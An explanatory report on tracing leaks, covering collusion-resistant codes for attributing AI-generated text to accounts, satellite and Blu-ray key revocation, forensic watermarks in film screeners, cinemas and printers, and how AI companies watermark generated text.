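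### Tracing AI text to one of many users

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) uses these codes to trace text from a language model to the account that requested it. Its example is a scammer whose chatbot pretends to be in love with its victims. A messaging platform that detects AI text can ban the bot, but the scammer can move to another platform. If the AI company could trace the messages to the scammer's account, it could close that account.

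The scheme starts with an ordinary watermark that shows only whether a text is marked. The company gives every user a codeword and creates two secret keys for each position in the code, one for 0 and one for 1. As the model writes, the program picks a random position in the code for each block of text, meaning a stretch unpredictable enough to carry the ordinary watermark. It then marks the block with the key for the user's bit at that position. To trace a text, the company tests it with all the keys and runs the code's tracing procedure on the bits it finds.

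For films, the marking assumption depends on what pirates can do. For AI text, most of it follows from the watermark's low false positive rate. If every colluder has a 0 at some position, the model has never used the key for 1 at that position to write any of their text, so the detector will almost never find a 1 there. Colluders may be able to erase bits, but they will almost never be able to introduce a bit that none of them has.

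The guarantee covers up to c colluders among n users. If a text contains close enough versions of at least k blocks that the model wrote for them, the trace will identify at least one colluder and no innocent user, except with negligible probability. The required k grows in proportion to

c² (log c)² log n × λ,

where λ sets how small the probability of failure must be. The blocks can come from different conversations, and users can adjust their prompts as they go. Earlier proofs covered only a single response to a single prompt.

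The proof requires the ordinary watermark to be undetectable, meaning no efficient test can distinguish marked from unmarked output. Many published watermarks don't meet this condition. Without it, colluders might tell which blocks carry which bits. The guarantee would then hold only if the final text included nearly everything the model wrote for them. The ordinary watermark must also keep working when users adapt their prompts. Cohen and colleagues proved this for one existing scheme, by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, but only for blocks that survive word for word. They conjecture that two schemes that tolerate some editing would also qualify.

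Tracing takes much more text than detection, for which a single block is enough. To recover a whole codeword of L bits, with a chance f that any bit is missing, it is enough to have

k = L (ln L + ln(1/f))

blocks. If nobody colludes, recovering the 30 bits needed to distinguish a billion users takes about 520 blocks, with f at one in a million. For two colluders among only 1,000 users, Laarhoven and de Weger's code has about 1,100 bits, and the formula gives about 23,000 blocks. Cohen and colleagues show that codes which tolerate missing bits require fewer blocks in the long run, but the code they use to prove this has a very large constant factor. Even if a block were a single ten-word sentence, 23,000 of them would come to 230,000 words. A scam operation might produce that much text, but a student's essay would be far too short.

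## Tracing and disabling pirate decoders in satellite television and Blu-ray

A company that has traced a leaked key still has to stop pirates from using it. Satellite broadcasters and the designers of Blu-ray built revocation into their systems for this purpose.

### How revocation works

A disc or broadcast that supports revocation has two parts, a header and a body. The body is the film, encrypted with a key chosen for that film. The header contains several copies of the film key, each encrypted with a different key that some group of players holds. A player uses one of its own keys to decrypt a copy of the film key, then uses the film key to decrypt the film. To revoke a player, the company writes the next header without using any of that player's keys, so the player can't recover the film key.

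Keeping the header short is hard when there are millions of players. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) gives two solutions for devices such as disc players, which may never go online and so must rely on the keys installed at the factory.

The simpler solution arranges the players at the tips of a branching tree. Every branching point has a key, and each player holds all the keys between its own tip and the root. Suppose there are eight players. If none is revoked, a single entry encrypted with the root key serves them all. To revoke player 3, the company has to avoid the root key, the key for players 1 to 4 and the key for players 3 and 4. It can still reach everyone else with three entries, one for players 5 to 8, one for players 1 and 2, and one for player 4. Revoking r players out of N takes about

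r log₂(N/r)

entries, and each player stores about log₂ N keys.

The second solution adds keys for groups with a gap in them, such as "players 1 to 8 except player 3", so one entry is enough to exclude one player. Revoking r of N players takes at most 2r − 1 header entries, but each player must store about ½(log₂ N)² keys. With a million players and 1,000 of them revoked, the simpler scheme needs about 10,000 entries and the second at most 1,999, but the second requires each player to store about 200 keys instead of 20.

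Pay television had already used a tree of this kind. According to Anderson's *Copyright and DRM*, an operator using Eurocrypt needed fewer than fifty messages to change the master key for ten million customers and exclude a pirate.

### Black Sunday

Pay-television companies kept their keys in smartcards, plastic cards containing a small computer, because a card was cheaper to replace than a receiver. A card still cost several dollars, and most customers paid less than $20 a month, so operators didn't want to issue new cards more than once a year. But in the mid-1990s pirates could copy a new card within months. By mid-1995, Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. Operators therefore looked for ways to disable pirate cards by satellite.

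The best-known attempt was by DirecTV, the leading US satellite broadcaster. Hackers had learned to alter the "H" cards it shipped from late 1996 to early 1999 to open every channel. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes a four-year contest over these cards. DirecTV first broadcast a program that searched cards for hacked code and damaged it. Hackers responded by blocking all changes to their cards. DirecTV then began sending every card a few bytes of data at a time and reprogrammed receivers to reject cards without them, so pirates had to accept each update or lose their channels.

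By November 2000 DirecTV had sent 63 updates, and hackers had realised that together they formed a program. DirecTV activated it on Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl. The program put an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that nobody could rewrite, which made the card useless.

Nobody published a reliable count of the cards destroyed. The Los Angeles Business Journal put the number at hundreds of thousands. Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back* reported that more than 200,000 people had lost access, most of them in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence and hacked cards were legal. A pirate website quoted in Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* estimated that 75 to 80% of hacked cards had failed.

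DirecTV could do this without tracing anyone, because it needed only a reliable difference between hacked cards and genuine ones. The effect didn't last. Pirates who used a computer in place of a card were unaffected, and dealers were soon advertising repairs, as Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reported. A DirecTV spokesman called such countermeasures "a short-term solution". The company also had to replace its cards. According to Next TV's *Feds Indict 17 as Satellite Card Hackers*, the fourth generation was still unbroken, as far as the company knew, when US prosecutors charged 17 people with hacking the earlier ones.

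The timing of the cutoff also mattered. Anderson argues that an operator should let a pirate build up a customer base before disabling its cards. In the meantime, the pirate will drive out competitors, and when its cards stop working, its customers will stop trusting it. If the operator waits too long, though, the pirate may earn enough to become a lasting problem.

### Suing people from a customer list

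A satellite dish only receives, so DirecTV couldn't detect who was watching without paying. Instead, it pursued the shops that sold pirate equipment. In 2001 it obtained court orders to seize goods and records from several businesses without warning. One was Fulfillment Plus, a Californian firm that shipped orders for online sellers, according to SpaceDaily's *DirecTV Shuts Down Satellite Pirates* (2001). The firm's records showed what each customer had bought.

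DirecTV wrote to the buyers, telling them to settle or face a lawsuit. *Should Satellite Pirates Walk the Plank?* (Preston, 2006) reproduces a letter from June 2003. In it, DirecTV told the recipient that business records showed a purchase of "illegal signal theft equipment" and that damages could reach $10,000 per violation, or $100,000 for modifying devices. To settle, recipients had to hand over the equipment, promise not to steal the signal again and pay about $3,500. That sum would have bought nearly five years of satellite television at the average price of $61 a month.

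DirecTV sent over 170,000 of these letters and filed more than 24,000 federal lawsuits, according to *Satellite TV Giant Will No Longer Prosecute Users for Mere Possession* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposed the campaign. East Bay Express wrote in *There's No Such Thing as Free HBO* that the company was threatening to sue everybody on the customer lists it had seized, in what might be the largest legal action in US history.

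The main criticism was that sales records showed what people had bought but not what they had done with it. Researchers, security engineers and hobbyists also used smartcard programmers, and companies used smartcards to control entry to buildings. EFF and a legal clinic at Stanford received hundreds of calls and emails from worried buyers, but those don't establish how many were innocent. Settlements don't either, because paying $3,500 could be cheaper than hiring a lawyer. But the campaign was so large that even if 95% of the recipients had been pirates, 8,500 letters would have gone to people who weren't.

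After talks with EFF and the clinic, DirecTV agreed to stop suing people merely for buying general-purpose smartcard equipment and to look into every substantial claim of innocence. It continued to investigate buyers of devices designed mainly for satellite piracy.

Courts disagreed about what purchase records could prove. In *DIRECTV, Inc. v. Treworgy* (Pryor, 2004), DirecTV relied on Fulfillment Plus records to sue Mike Treworgy, who had bought two pirate devices, for possessing and using them. A federal appeals court held that possession was a crime but that DirecTV couldn't sue over it, because the law allowed such lawsuits only against people who had intercepted, disclosed or intentionally used a communication. DirecTV had made the same claim in about 1,800 Florida complaints.

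DirecTV could still sue over actual use, but judges differed on whether it had proved any. Higginbotham, writing for another appeals court, upheld a ruling against the company on its claims of signal interception. But a trial court found one buyer, Scott Webb, liable because he had bought satellite hardware as well as pirate devices (Clifton, 2008). Courts found purchase records most persuasive when other evidence supported them.

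### Keys and tracing on Blu-ray discs

The Advanced Access Content System, or AACS, protected both Blu-ray and its rival HD-DVD. It used a variation of Naor and colleagues' second scheme. Princeton CITP's *AACS*, a 2007 series of blog posts by the computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman, explains that each player had its own set of keys, so the body that ran AACS could blacklist one player without disabling the others. A blacklisted player would still play discs already sold, because nobody could change their headers.

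The authority first had to find out which player's keys had leaked. If pirates ran a website that unlocked discs for visitors, the authority could send it a fake header that only half of all players could open. Each test would halve the number of suspect players, so about thirty would identify one player among a billion.

Tracing was much slower if the pirates combined keys from many players. Jin and Lotspiech (2009) explain in *Unifying Broadcast Encryption and Traitor Tracing for Content Protection* that the number of tests grows in proportion to T³ log T, where T is the number of players whose keys the pirates hold. They estimate that with 100 sets of keys and one minute per test, tracing could take 15 years.

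Test headers don't help if pirates publish only a decrypted film or the key to a single disc, because there is no pirate decoder to test. AACS dealt with this using *sequence keys*. A studio could make, say, eight slightly different versions of a short scene and encrypt each with a different key. Each player could decrypt one version, which varied between players. If a pirated copy appeared online, checking which version of each such scene it contained would cut the number of suspect players to about an eighth each time.

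In the scheme Jin and Lotspiech describe, each film could exist in 256 overall versions, and each player had one key for each of 255 films. A single pirated film would leave one in every 256 players under suspicion. Four pirated films could distinguish among more than four billion players, if all four came from the same player.

### A slow start in 2007

In early 2007, hackers began publishing keys to individual HD-DVD discs. They had taken the keys from WinDVD, a program for playing discs on a PC, and possibly from another program, PowerDVD. Websites claimed to have keys for about fifty discs, roughly a third of those on sale at Amazon.

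In February someone using the name Arnezami published a more powerful *processing key*, which apparently unlocked every disc then on sale. Players calculate processing keys from their own device keys, and each disc lists the processing keys that will open it. Princeton CITP found that every disc seemed to list the same 512, although the authority could have varied the list from disc to disc. Hackers therefore needed only one of them, and from that key the authority could learn only that the source was among about 0.2% of players. With varied lists, hackers would have had to publish many keys, and each one would have narrowed the search. Legal notices to websites that repeated the key couldn't make it secret again.

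The studios weren't using sequence keys either. Princeton CITP had not seen or heard of a disc that contained them. Felten couldn't explain why the authority had made every manufacturer support tracing and then barely used it. One reader of the blog suggested there was nothing to trace, since everyone knew the keys came from two software players. That is plausible for the first leaks, but it doesn't explain why the authority let one key open every disc. The system's complexity may also have been a reason. It had four revocation mechanisms and well over a dozen kinds of keys, according to a 2007 Chaos Computer Club talk.

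Even an authority that knew which player to blacklist might have had good reason to wait. Halderman imagined an attacker who has the keys from one player, keeps them secret and publishes only the keys to individual films. Blacklisting the player makes its keys useless for future films, so the attacker no longer has a reason to keep them secret, and publishing them would unlock every older disc. The authority may do better to tolerate a few leaked films, and a clever attacker will leak few enough that waiting remains the better choice.

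### The race between breaking and replacing keys

In Freedom to Tinker's *AACS*, Felten modelled the contest between attackers and the authority by comparing two times. C is the average number of days attackers need to break another player, and L measures how long a film stays commercially valuable. The revenue a film earns because of copy protection declines in proportion to e^(−t/L), where t is days since release. Attackers can use a broken player to unlock every film already on sale. The authority can then blacklist that player, which protects later films until the next break.

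The studios keep approximately

C / (C + L)

of the revenue that perfect protection would have added. The formula is easy to derive if attackers use each break immediately. A film earns a share (1/L)e^(−t/L) of that revenue per day, and the chance that it is still protected on day t is e^(−t/C). Multiplying the two and adding up over all days gives

∫₀^∞ (1/L) e^(−t/L) e^(−t/C) dt = C / (C + L).

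Felten's model also lets attackers save up a break until more films are on sale, but the answer comes out about the same.

If attackers need 30 days to break each player and films have a commercial lifetime of 120 days, the studios keep 20% of the extra revenue. If each break takes a year, they keep about 75%. Felten had no good data but guessed that a break would take weeks and films would sell for months, which would be bad news for AACS. The model may overestimate the studios' share, because in it the authority can blacklist a player as soon as attackers use it. In practice, every day spent tracing the leak gives attackers more films. On the other hand, attackers in the model try to do as much financial damage as possible, which Felten doubted was true of real attackers.

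### The limits of AACS tracing

Sequence keys would have had trouble with a large number of pirates even if every studio had used them. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu analysed the scheme with its designers' suggested settings and found that the number of keys stored in each player limited it to at most 85 revocations, very few for a mass-market product. After that, players would need new keys, which is often impossible for players already in people's homes. The scheme could identify at most nine colluding players, and with more it might accuse innocent ones.

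Revocation also made later tracing harder. Many players shared each sequence key, so revoking one pirate's keys also disabled keys held by innocent owners, who then needed other keys to play the disc. The studio therefore had to divide its versions of the film among several sets of keys. With 256 versions and four sets, for example, each set would have only 64 versions, so a pirated copy would reveal less about its source. Jin and Lotspiech put the limit on revocations even lower, at about 40 for their sample settings.

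A studio couldn't avoid the problem by adding a separate revocation system. Pirates with two players could use one player's keys in the tracing system and the other's in the revocation system, so the authority would identify and blacklist the first player without stopping them. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu therefore designed schemes that combine the two tasks and have no fixed limit on revocations. Jin and Lotspiech also combined them, in a design that they say reduced tracing from years to hours, and AACS adopted it in its final specification. Those figures describe the design's expected performance and don't measure how many pirates it caught.

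The market for discs was shrinking in any case. HD-DVD never caught on, and Anderson writes that broadband and cheap memory sticks destroyed both HD-DVD and Blu-ray.

### Why leaked weights cannot be revoked

Revocation was useful because new content kept coming, which gave companies repeated chances to refuse access. A satellite pirate who had recorded last night's match still wanted to see the next one, and the owner of a blacklisted disc player couldn't watch new films.

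Weights that leak in usable form are more like a decrypted film than a leaked key, because whoever has them never has to decrypt another header. The company also can't disable the copies the way DirecTV disabled pirate cards on Black Sunday. That worked because the cards had to keep accepting data from the satellite, whereas a copied model can run on someone else's computer without any data from its maker.

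If a trace identifies the partner that leaked the weights, the company can refuse to send that partner its next model. This punishes the partner and protects future models, just as blacklisting a player protected future discs, but it doesn't affect the leaked model. Cloud companies could refuse to run the leaked model, but other copies would still work, so this would be more like removing a pirated film from a website than revoking a key.

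When customers use a model over the internet, every request goes through the company's servers, so the company can block further requests by closing the account. It is also better able than DirecTV was to decide whom to cut off, because it can see what each account is doing instead of relying on a list of people who bought suspicious equipment. But someone who loses one account may be able to open another, so the remedy depends on how well the company checks new customers.

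## Hidden marks in film screeners, cinema prints and printed pages

Film studios had the opposite problem from DirecTV, which had a list of names but often no proof of piracy. A film on a file-sharing site proved that somebody had leaked it, but anyone who had received a copy might have been responsible. Marks unique to each copy let studios identify which one had leaked, and several arrests followed. In the best-documented cases, investigators still needed other evidence to link the copy to a person.

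### What a cinema mark records

In 2005 Digital Cinema Initiatives, a joint venture of seven Hollywood studios, published a specification for digital cinemas. The specification devoted 80 pages to security and included watermarks, under the name "forensic marking" (Bechtold, 2005, *DRM and movie theaters*).

The specification requires each mark to carry at least 35 bits. Sixteen of them record the time of year to within 15 minutes, and the other 19 identify the location, which is enough for about 524,000 places. The cinema's equipment adds the mark while the film is playing, so a studio can send every cinema the same file.

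The equipment must fit the whole 35-bit message into every five minutes of film, and investigators may use up to half an hour of a recording, or six repetitions, to recover it. The message rate is seven bits per minute, the same rate that made codes against collusion so long for video. A cinema mark can be short because it is a plain label without such a code.

To trace the label to a cinema, the studio needs a register of equipment. Cinepedia describes one, the Trusted Device List, which records each approved device's certificate and the cinema that has it. The playback system also keeps a log that the studio can inspect. Together, the list and the log can identify the screen and time of the showing, but not the person who recorded it. TweakTown's *Audio Watermark to be used to catch Cammers* reports a proposal to locate the camera to within 44 cm by hiding a watermark in the sound, though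 someone would still have to find out who had been sitting there.

### The Academy screeners of 2004

A screener is a copy of a film that a studio lends to awards voters. Before the 2004 Oscars, studios put an identifying mark on every screener they sent to members of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suspected Movie Pirate Arrested*. In early January, Warner Bros. told the FBI that *The Last Samurai* and *Mystic River* were available online.

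The mark was new that season. The FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested For Criminal Copyright Infringement in Connection with Prohibited Release* (2004) explains that the mark identified the individual tape, which the studio could then match to a recipient. The US Department of Justice (2004) announced that the marks on seven films all led to Carmine Caridi, an actor who had been an Academy member for about 22 years. A thief might have intercepted one tape in the post, but was unlikely to have intercepted seven sent to the same man.

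Caridi admitted sending his screeners to Russell Sprague, a friend in Illinois. He said he had done so for five years and thought Sprague was a film buff who only wanted to watch them. Each awards season, Sprague sent him FedEx envelopes and shipping labels. The FBI searched Sprague's home and found duplicating equipment and hundreds of screeners, many already converted to DVD.

The marks identified the man who had received the tapes, and he led the FBI to Sprague, who had copied them. It is less clear who first put the films online. Sprague told investigators that he made up to six copies of each screener for friends and relatives. He also gave copies to a third person, whom the complaint did not identify, in return for free use of a FedEx account.

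Sprague pleaded guilty in April 2004 to one count of criminal copyright infringement, which carried a maximum of three years in prison. He was still awaiting sentence that November. The Academy expelled Caridi, and Warner Bros. sued him. In *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. v. Caridi* (2004), Judge Stephen Wilson of the US District Court for the Central District of California ordered him to pay $300,000, the maximum for two films, plus $9,600 in legal fees.

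The civil case did not test the watermark. Caridi never responded to the lawsuit, so Judge Wilson had to accept Warner's account of what Caridi had done. Wilson did not mention the watermark in his order. He relied on Caridi's written promise not to let anyone copy the screeners and on the warnings that appeared during the films, and he noted that Caridi had personally signed for *The Last Samurai*.

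Anderson writes in *Copyright and DRM* that lawyers use contracts and similar documents to prove that a client owns a work, because technical evidence might confuse a jury. He adds that using a mark as evidence can mean disclosing the secret key in court, so a company may need several keys. The studios avoided that difficulty because Sprague pleaded guilty and Caridi stayed silent.

Tracing the tapes also came too late to stop the films from spreading. Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004) reported that pirates in more than 21 countries had made discs from Caridi's screener and two cinema recordings. Even if Caridi had kept his tape, the pirates would still have had the cinema recordings.

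### A recipient who denied seeing the disc

In December 2015 a screener of Quentin Tarantino's *The Hateful Eight* appeared online. A watermark showed that it came from the disc sent to Andrew Kosove, joint head of the production company Alcon Entertainment, according to a Hollywood Reporter article quoted in Techdirt's *Hateful Eight Pirated From The Inside, Widely Available*. An office assistant had signed for the disc. Kosove said he had never seen it and promised that the company would do its own investigation, according to TorrentFreak's *FBI Investigates Hollywood Ties to Pirated ‘Hateful Eight’ Screener*.

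The watermark doesn't contradict Kosove's denial. It identified the disc, and anyone who handled the disc after it left the distributor could have copied it or passed it on. FBI agents went to Alcon's offices to find out who had done so, but the press had already published Kosove's name. If he was telling the truth, he came under suspicion even though the mark was read correctly.

Caridi's case was easier partly because he had signed for the tape of *The Last Samurai* himself and had agreed in writing to know where his screeners were at all times. An agreement like that lets a studio hold a recipient responsible for losing a copy, which is much easier to prove than leaking it.

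A copy can also change hands several times before it goes online. In 2003 a judge sentenced Kerry Gonzalez, an insurance underwriter, to six months of home confinement for posting an unfinished version of *The Hulk*. He had got it from a friend at an advertising agency working on the film's marketing. A mark on the agency's copy could have led investigators to the agency, but they would have had to find the friend and Gonzalez by other means.

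People further down such a chain also have less reason to worry about a mark, because it identifies someone else. That may be why marked screeners were still turning up online more than a decade after the Caridi case made the technique public. Fortune (2015) reported that the group that released *The Hateful Eight* later apologised, but only for the trouble caused by releasing it so early.

### From a cinema to a person

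A case in the Indian state of Kerala shows how much work can remain after investigators identify the cinema where a film was recorded. On 16 May 2024 someone recorded the new film *Guruvayoor Ambala Nadayil* from the screen, and copies soon spread on Telegram. The film's producer complained to the police a week later. In The News Minute's *How piracy of a Malayalam movie led to arrest of man*, a police officer recalls that the company that supplied the cinema's technology took about 30 days to identify the venue, the Ariesplex in Thiruvananthapuram. By then the police could no longer get security-camera footage, and the investigation stalled.

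The police restarted the investigation by estimating from the camera angle which seat the recording came from. Booking records gave them a phone number for that seat. Someone had used the same number to book seats for several other films on their opening days. But the phone was in another state during the show, so whoever was carrying it could not have made the recording.

The police asked the cinema to tell them about the next booking from the same number, rather than question that person. The booking came on 25 July. They waited for the recording to begin and arrested two men, one of whom later became a witness. The other had fixed a phone to a tripod in his seat's cupholder. According to the police, he confessed to making the earlier recording and said someone paid him 5,000 rupees, about $60, for each film. TorrentFreak's *Indian Police Pinpoint Seat of Movie “Camming” Pirate* confirms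 that investigators used watermarks to find the cinema. Catching him there also depended on booking records, phone locations and his return to the cinema.

British investigators have also had to rely on luck and ordinary records. After cinemas reopened in May 2021, investigators traced two copies of a new film to London cinemas six miles apart and found that the same man had made both. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Movie Cammers Plagued UK Cinemas After COVID Shut Them Down* reports that he had filled in and signed the government's mandatory Covid contact-tracing form. From July, investigators traced three more recordings to London cinemas. The industry reported that it had identified the people responsible but had not yet located them.

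Watermarks seem to have mattered more in the prosecution of Craig Farrugia, who recorded several films at a drive-in cinema in Sydney in about 2009. IF Magazine (2012) calls them pivotal to the case. Investigators matched his recordings to pirate DVDs they had bought in seven countries. Two years later, police caught another man recording a film's soundtrack at the same drive-in.

### Whether recording in cinemas fell

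The best evidence of a decline comes from Britain. In the summer of 2022, at least four high-quality recordings appeared online, and investigators traced them to two cinemas in Liverpool. A court convicted a 24-year-old man in 2023. After August 2022, the industry's Film Content Protection Agency recorded no leaks from British or Irish cinemas until May 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *UK Pirate Movie Cammers Thwarted 104 Times in 2024, Seven Arrested*. That leak was only a soundtrack, recorded in Glasgow, which pirates combined with video recorded in Mexico.

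People kept trying to record films in cinemas. Cinemas reported 155 incidents in 2023 and 105 in 2024, when police arrested seven people. TorrentFreak's *There Were 140 Piracy ‘Incidents’ in UK Cinemas Last Year* gives the 2018 figure, a record at the time. The figures include only incidents that staff noticed, so better training could raise them even if fewer people were recording.

The agency credits the decline mainly to cinema staff. It trained more than 1,500 of them in 2024 and pays rewards to those who catch someone recording. TorrentFreak suggests that poor recordings are also less attractive now that films reach home viewers so soon. Marks helped investigators find the Liverpool cinemas, and the conviction may have discouraged others, but the figures cannot separate that effect from staff training or earlier home releases.

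There is little sign that cinema recording has fallen worldwide. Screen Daily reported that in about 2009 the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, blamed cinema recordings for 90% of first unauthorised copies. The British agency has since given a figure of over 90% for pirated versions of new films. Both figures are industry estimates of a share, so neither shows how many recordings people made. But the US Trade Representative still complained of a "proliferation" of camera recordings in a 2025 report quoted by the Free State Foundation (2025). Pirates need only one good recording from anywhere, so stopping British leaks does little for a film that also opens in countries with weaker enforcement.

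### Printer dots and Reality Winner

Many colour printers and copiers print a code on every page in yellow dots about a tenth of a millimetre wide, too faint to notice. On some machines the pattern repeats about 150 times on an A4 sheet. The code contains the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing, according to Quartz. Xerox and Canon introduced such codes in the 1980s to help catch currency forgers. Anderson writes that they apparently did so under a secret agreement with one or more governments, and that the practice became public in a Dutch court case in 2004.

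Like a cinema mark, the dots identify a machine and a time. They became famous in June 2017, when the news site The Intercept published scans of a top-secret report by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Robert Graham, head of the firm Errata Security, decoded the dots and found that a printer with the serial number 29535218 had printed the report on 9 May (Fortune, 2017). He thought the NSA almost certainly had a record of who used it.

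By then the FBI had arrested Reality Winner, a contractor at an NSA site in Georgia. Many reports said the dots helped lead to her arrest, including Techdirt's *How Document-Tracking Dots Helped The FBI Track Down Russian Hacking Doc Leaker* (2017). But Bitdefender pointed out that the FBI arrested her before The Intercept published the document, so Graham's decoding cannot have led to the arrest.

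The FBI's explanation, given by agent Garrick (2017) in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, did not involve dots. In that account, the investigation began when The Intercept contacted the NSA on 30 May and gave it a copy of the document. NSA staff noticed creases in the pages, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. An internal audit showed that six people had printed the report. The NSA checked their desk computers and found that only Winner had been in email contact with The Intercept. Garrick spoke to her at home on 3 June, and she admitted printing the report and sending it by post.

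The print log reduced the suspects to six, but the email evidence against Winner was weaker than it sounds. She had written to ask for a podcast transcript and received a confirmation, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept*. Those messages had nothing to do with the leak, and an innocent colleague who had made the same request would have looked equally suspicious. Gizmodo reported that the government also knew a reporter had told a different contractor that the document came in an envelope postmarked Augusta, where Winner lived. Her confession removed most of the doubt.

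Garrick wrote that his affidavit did not include everything he knew, so the NSA may have read the dots as well. If it did, it could have compared the time and printer they encoded with its log, which would have been better evidence against Winner than her emails. But the dots could identify someone only when combined with a log, and the NSA could already identify the six people from its log alone.

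### A leak with poor records

In May 2022 Politico published a draft of the US Supreme Court's decision overturning the constitutional right to abortion. *Statement of the Court Concerning the Leak Investigation* (2023) includes a report by the Court's marshal, who investigated the leak. The investigation had some advantages at the start. Apart from the justices, 82 employees had access to the draft, and the Court knew all their names. They had also agreed to confidentiality rules.

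At least 34 employees had printed the draft, many of them more than once. Some of the Court's network printers kept hardly any logs. Many desk printers were not on the network, and these typically logged only the last 60 documents. Investigators checked the logs of 46 such printers and found nothing relevant. Experts also compared the published image with sample pages from the Court's machines, again without result.

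The investigators then interviewed 97 people, who all denied leaking the draft and signed sworn statements. None of this identified the leaker, and SCOTUSblog reported in 2026 that the Justice Department under President Biden had not done so either. The marshal recommended giving fewer people access to sensitive documents and tracking who prints and copies them.

### What the successful traces had in common

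Successful investigators had a short list of suspects, or a way to make one. Academy members were few compared with a film's audience, and only six people had printed the NSA report. Anyone can go to a cinema, but a mark that identifies the screen and time narrows the suspects to the people at one showing. Investigators did not report anyone combining several marked copies in these cases, so the marks did not need a long code to resist collusion.

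They could also identify the people on the list. The Academy and the NSA knew who their members and staff were. In Kerala the police had only a phone number, and its user turned out not to have made the recording. Caridi and Winner had accepted duties of confidentiality, which made it easier to punish them once investigators had identified them. Cinema audiences don't sign such agreements, so prosecutors rely on laws against recording, such as India's, which carries a prison sentence of up to three years.

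Leakers were easier to trace when they did not know how it could be done. Caridi had sent out screeners for years before the studios introduced the new marks. The man in Kerala returned to the same cinema ten weeks after his earlier recording, apparently unaware that the police had found it. Tracing becomes harder once a method is known. Anderson notes that software can now remove printer dots from a document before someone leaks it.

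Tracing leaks also depended heavily on ordinary records. A company that gives marked weights to a few business partners can expect to know who they are and to have contracts with them. But each partner has many employees, and any of them might leak the weights, as an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers did. Even a correct trace may then identify only the organisation, as happened to the FBI at Alcon. To find the employee, the partner would need its own records of who had copied the weights. The company can require such records in the contract, but it has to do so before the leak.

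## How AI companies mark text, images and files

Film studios gave each recipient a differently marked copy, but AI companies now mostly use the same marks for every user. These marks are meant to show that a company's model helped produce a text or picture. Text is hard to mark because readers can see every word, so the mark has to lie in choices between words that would work equally well.

### Hiding a signal in random choices

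A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, but for simplicity the examples here treat every token as a word. At each step the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally determines which one is chosen.

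In 2022, Aaronson was a computer scientist working at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he proposed replacing the random number a language model uses to pick each word with one that only looks random. A cryptographic function calculates this number from a secret key and the previous few words. Someone with the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether the words in a text fit the numbers, while anyone without it sees only ordinary variation.

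The function gives each candidate word its own number r between 0 and 1. If the model gives that word the probability p, the program picks the word with the largest value of

r^(1/p).

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and gets the number 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and gets 0.7. The values are about 0.31 and 0.41, so the model writes "grey". Over many different numbers, the model picks "grey" 40% of the time, the same as without a watermark. But the chosen words tend to have numbers close to 1, whereas the numbers in unmarked text average one half, and the detector looks for that difference.

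An OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, built a working prototype, and Aaronson said that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. OpenAI didn't release it. Aaronson says in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the company worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year and that staff had argued over it for roughly two years. Nemecek and colleagues' argument about incentives fits this case well, since no competitor had to mark its text either.

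### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a different method, in which detection takes little more than counting. Before the model writes each word, a program uses the previous word to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The program then makes the green words more likely. In one test, it multiplied the weight of every green word by about 7.4, which makes the model pick a green word 88% of the time when many words fit equally well. The division changes with the previous word, so no word is always green.

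A detector that knows the rule can recreate the lists without running the model. If it finds G green words among T words, the score is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4),

which measures how many standard deviations the count is above what chance would produce. In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector finds 130, z is about 4.2, and the chance of so high a score in unmarked text is about 1 in 100,000.

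That isn't the chance that a text with this score is unmarked, which also depends on how much marked text is in circulation.

The calculation also treats every word as a separate coin toss. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a person who writes the full name twenty times gets twenty green words from a single toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

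"A Watermark for Large Language Models" reports a test on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, generated by a small open model, with a detection threshold of z = 4. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts. They contained an average of 159.5 green tokens, the ones the watermark favours, and 129 were needed for detection. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, including passages the model had memorised from human writing.

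### Choosing words by tournament

Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, keeps Aaronson's principle but picks the next word through a knockout tournament (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

A program combines the secret key with the previous four tokens to produce a seed. It draws a set of candidates, say eight, according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear several times. The program uses the seed to assign every word a 0 or 1, then pairs the candidates. A word with a 1 beats a word with a 0, and the program breaks ties at random. The four winners go into a second round with new values from the seed, and the model writes the winner of the third round. Likely words are still chosen more often because they appear more often among the candidates.

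The detector recalculates the values and averages them over all the words and rounds. Unmarked text should average one half. How far marked text rises above that depends on how uncertain the model was. In the first round, the two candidates in a pair are different words with probability 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the squared probabilities of all the words. If they differ, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, because it has a 0 only when both words do. If they are the same word, it has a 1 half the time. The winner's average value is therefore

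1/2 + 1/4 (1 − Σp²).

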